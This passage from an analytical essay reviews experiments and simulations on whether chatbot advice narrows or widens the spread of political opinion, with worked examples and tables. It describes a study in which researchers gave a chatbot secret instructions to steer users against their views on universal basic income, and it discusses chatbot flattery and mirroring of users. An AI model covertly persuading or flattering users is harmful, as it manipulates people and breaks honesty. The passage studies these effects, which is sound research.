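| Change in opinions (0–10 scale) | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, *America in One Room* questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, Meta questions | −0.13 | +0.10 |
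| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the spread as defined earlier. If the standard deviation starts at 3 points, a rise of 0.11 increases the spread by about 7%, and a fall of 0.13 reduces it by about 8%. The change in the partisan gap after people talked to a chatbot was too small to distinguish from zero.

The rise in the standard deviation was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared opinions before and after the conversations. But people may use the scale differently the second time they answer the same questions, whatever they discussed in between. The control group helps separate this effect from that of the chatbot's advice. The difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07), meaning a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if discussing the proposals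 had no effect on the spread. So the experiment doesn't establish that chatbots drive opinions apart.

Hewitt and colleagues found no sign of a fall in the standard deviation of opinions, which counts against a strong narrowing effect. If every participant had given a weight of 0.1 to the same answer and opinions had not otherwise changed, a standard deviation of 3 would have fallen by 0.3.

They suggest mirroring may be the reason, but did not test this. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between a chatbot's flattering, unchallenging manner and changes in opinion. That is weak evidence against mirroring as the explanation, because the chatbot behaved this way in almost all their conversations, leaving few others for comparison.

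Opinions can spread out without mirroring. Suppose the residents at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 move to 3, 3, 5, 5 and 9 after separate conversations. Their average stays at 5 and their movements are uncorrelated with their starting positions, but the spread rises from 4 to 4.8. In *DeliberationBench*, individual ratings changed by about one point on average (0.94 on the *America in One Room* questions and 1.30 on the Meta ones). Changes of that size could account for the whole rise in spread if their directions were unrelated to where people started.

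The contrast with deliberative polls may also be due more to contact between people than to the chatbots. In a deliberative poll, Democrats and Republicans talk to each other, the kind of contact that shrinks slow patterns of disagreement. The chatbot's users talked to nobody from the other party. The polls also gave everyone the same briefing material, and they took place in earlier years with different participants.

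How the conversations began could also matter. The suggested opening message asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help the user "explore my own views", which invites different conversations with different people. A resident who just asks whether the congestion charge is a good idea is more likely to get the answer the chatbot commonly gives.

Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how the six models influenced opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This supports the idea that rival companies' chatbots can act like a single advisor. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

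### Movement between opposing groups

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice brought people who initially leaned in opposite directions closer together, compared with a control group. The control group is essential because groups defined by their first answers tend to move closer together even without advice, because someone who gives an unusually high answer one day will often give a lower one the next.

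This happened even though the chatbot gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. A possible explanation is that people's own reasons were more one-sided than the chatbot's. If a resident can think of five arguments against the charge and none for it, a list with 62% against it is more balanced than her own.

The result doesn't contradict *DeliberationBench*, because the gap between groups can shrink while the overall spread grows. Suppose two opponents of the charge start at 2 and 4, and two supporters start at 6 and 8. If the opponents move to 1 and 6 and the supporters to 4 and 9, the gap between the group averages falls from 4 to 3, but the variance of all four opinions rises from 5 to 8.5. The experiments also covered different topics. Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions on 30 tasks, where people may have weaker commitments than on taxes or voting rules.

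Polarisation can also mean how people feel about the other side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans talked to chatbots from their own political side or the opposing one, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarisation fell when the chatbot went against expectations, either by disagreeing with someone on its own side or by agreeing with someone on the other.

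People who talked with a chatbot from the opposing side that agreed with them felt warmer towards that side and thought its members' opinions were closer to their own. Those who talked with a chatbot from their own side that disagreed with them mainly felt less warm towards their own side and more distant from its opinions. Both changes count as lower polarisation, but both can happen without anyone changing their opinion on an issue. The experiment measured feelings and perceived differences, so it can't show whether the spread of opinions actually narrowed.

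### Eight weeks of use

People normally use a chatbot for months, mostly to discuss other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to these conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks.

For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was instructed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

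The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by an estimated 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features after five weeks to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who did get the message, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, which suggests that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

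Velez and colleagues present these figures as average movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. But it argued against each user's own position, so movement in that direction also brings the two sides together. Their separate estimates for supporters and opponents show by how much, in standard deviations:

| | Shift among opponents | Shift among supporters | Narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
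| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| One open conversation | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

An open conversation can therefore bring people's opinions much closer together if the advisor contradicts everyone. No company sells such a chatbot, and an ordinary shared advisor would agree with one side and disagree with the other. The conditions were unusually favourable to convergence, yet eight weeks of scattered remarks produced very little of it.

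The results also give a rough idea of how much weight people give a chatbot. If the chatbot's position was two standard deviations from the user's, the open conversation had a weight of about 0.18, and the eight weeks of covert remarks had a total weight of less than 0.02. A reliance of 0.1, as in many of the earlier examples, is therefore plausible for a conversation about the issue but much too high for occasional mentions. Even a weight of 0.02 could matter between groups that otherwise hardly influence each other in eight weeks.

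Velez and colleagues give several reasons why a company might have more influence than their chatbot did, including that they changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. But a company might also have less influence, because few Americans have firm opinions on basic income and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Users also noticed the covert persuasion to some extent. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

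### Simulated discussions

Experiments with individuals leave out the conversations people have with one another afterwards. Grisold and Schneider tried to include these conversations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) by simulating 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Language models played all the participants and the advisor, so the study did not measure changes in human opinion.

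Each simulated person had a profile, gave a rating on a five-point scale with a short explanation, and then saw another simulated person's view. In some discussions, they also consulted a chatbot. They remembered their last four exchanges and gave a new rating in each of seven rounds. Some groups were closed, with four very similar members, while others were mixed, with seven members and links to different kinds of people.

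Grisold and Schneider then compared the final average ratings with and without the chatbot. A chatbot told to be neutral and given no information about the user changed the average by 0.123 points in closed groups and 0.069 in mixed ones. This fits the network theory, which suggests that an outside source should matter most to groups that hear little else from outside.

Grisold and Schneider think the neutral chatbot weakened echo chambers by pulling closed groups towards the middle of the scale. But their measure ignores direction, so a group that moved 0.1 points towards the middle counts the same as one that moved 0.1 points towards an extreme. It also uses only the group's average, so it can't show whether the members moved closer together or further apart.

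Because the measure ignores direction, it also counts the small chance differences between two runs of the same simulation as influence. These differences are usually larger when an average covers fewer people, or people who repeat one another. Both are true of the closed groups, so some of the gap between 0.123 and 0.069 may be noise.

The simulated people may also not behave like real ones. The chatbot had the most influence when it knew the user's profile and had instructions to agree or disagree. In mixed groups, for example, a profile raised the effect of a disagreeing chatbot from 0.123 to 0.211 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models similar information about real people, the models became only slightly more persuasive. Grisold and Schneider present their simulation results as hypotheses to test in experiments with human participants.

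### The pull towards moderate views

The most widely discussed claim about whole populations comes from the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who argued on 28 March 2026 that social media is populist and polarising and that AI may be the opposite (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). Radio and television were expensive to enter and so favoured the views of elites and experts, while the printing press and TikTok gave radical voices a larger audience. Burn-Murdoch thinks chatbots are more like radio and television. According to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, he found that the information from all the major models clusters around mainstream interpretations of political and social issues.

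The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes and criticises Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of their initial position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

This calculation assumes, without testing, that chatbots persuade people. With a fixed weight of 20%, opinions must converge whenever the chatbot's answers vary less than the users' opinions do. The table shows how much of the original spread would remain for different degrees of mirroring (m), the number of points the answer moves when the user's opinion moves one point.

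| Mirroring (m) | Share of the original spread that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 (same answer for all) | 64% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 96% |
| 1 (user's own view) | 100% |
| 1.1 | 104% |

The analysis is still useful evidence about the chatbots' answers. If the weighted averages are more moderate than the users' initial opinions, the answers must be more moderate too.

Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch ignores mirroring, which *AI Pandering* found in most conversations. But the table shows that mirroring refutes Burn-Murdoch's claim only if the mirroring is nearly complete, or if people treat the AI's agreement as new evidence and become more certain.

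Rosen-Birch's criticism of the 20% weight is stronger. Burn-Murdoch supported that weight with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If people start at 50 and a model argues for 100, a weight of 20% shifts them by 10 points, which is roughly what the experiments found. But those models were told to persuade, and more than half the effect had disappeared a month later. In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation.

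The claim also combines moderate views with expert views, which can differ. If most residents are neutral about the charge and most transport economists support it, a chatbot that follows the economists moves the average opinion away from neutral. This could make opinion about the effect on traffic more accurate, but it would be a shift in the average.

### Use, wording and opinion in whole populations

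By 2026, about a tenth of people worldwide used chatbots for news weekly, according to the Reuters Institute survey discussed earlier. Politics is a small part of what people discuss with them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

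At those rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss politics or social issues about once every twelve days and an election about once every twenty weeks. But a minority of users probably account for most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that these users are likely to be the people most engaged in politics, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. On these figures, direct political advice may have too little weight to transform public opinion quickly, although people may also form political opinions from conversations about work, health or money.

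There is more evidence of change in language than in opinion. Grisold and Schneider cite research that found patterns typical of language models in academic papers and in people's speech. Sourati and colleagues made a related argument about texts that language models had polished. But these patterns alone don't show whether language has become less diverse, because a word that spreads from chatbots into speech might replace several others or add to people's vocabulary.

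Similar wording doesn't show that people hold similar beliefs, since a supporter and an opponent of the charge can polish their letters with the same chatbot and still disagree. In the experiment with autocomplete suggestions, even people who accepted none of the suggested words changed their opinions. A study that looked only for AI-written phrases in their essays would have missed the change.

Surveys of opinion avoid this problem, but people who use AI may already hold different opinions from people who don't. Suppose the residents at 4, 5 and 6 use a chatbot and those at 2 and 8 don't. The spread is 0.67 among users and 9 among non-users, even if the chatbot has never changed anyone's mind. People with moderate opinions may like or trust chatbots more. The same difficulty affects claims about social media, because people with radical opinions may be more inclined to post.

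Following the whole population over time avoids having to compare users with non-users, but other changes in the same years also affect opinion. If social media and party politics raised the spread of opinion from 4 to 5 while chatbots reduced it by 0.5, a survey would show a rise from 4 to 4.5. The trend would suggest that chatbots had widened the spread when they had in fact narrowed it. A fall would be just as hard to interpret if, for example, a bitter election campaign had recently ended.

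Campante and Hojman could avoid some of these problems because television reached different counties in different years. A chatbot on the web becomes available to a whole country on the same day. People then start using it at different times, but the timing depends partly on their age, work and interests.

Random assignment is a better solution if researchers also measure the spread of opinions. They would need to offer the chatbot to some whole workplaces or towns and not to others, because an experiment that assigns individuals misses the chatbot's effect on the people they talk to. They would also need to measure differences within and between groups separately, because the network model predicts that a shared advisor mainly reduces those between groups.

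Much of the data needed to measure the effect of a single conversation already exists. If everyone gave a weight of 0.1 to the same answer, the standard deviation of opinion would fall by 10%. An experiment as large as the one Velez and colleagues ran, with more than 1,000 people in each group it compared, could probably detect a change of about 8%. Hackenburg and colleagues had many times more participants and have published their data, so other researchers could use it to calculate the spread of opinion among people who heard the same argument, without running a new experiment.
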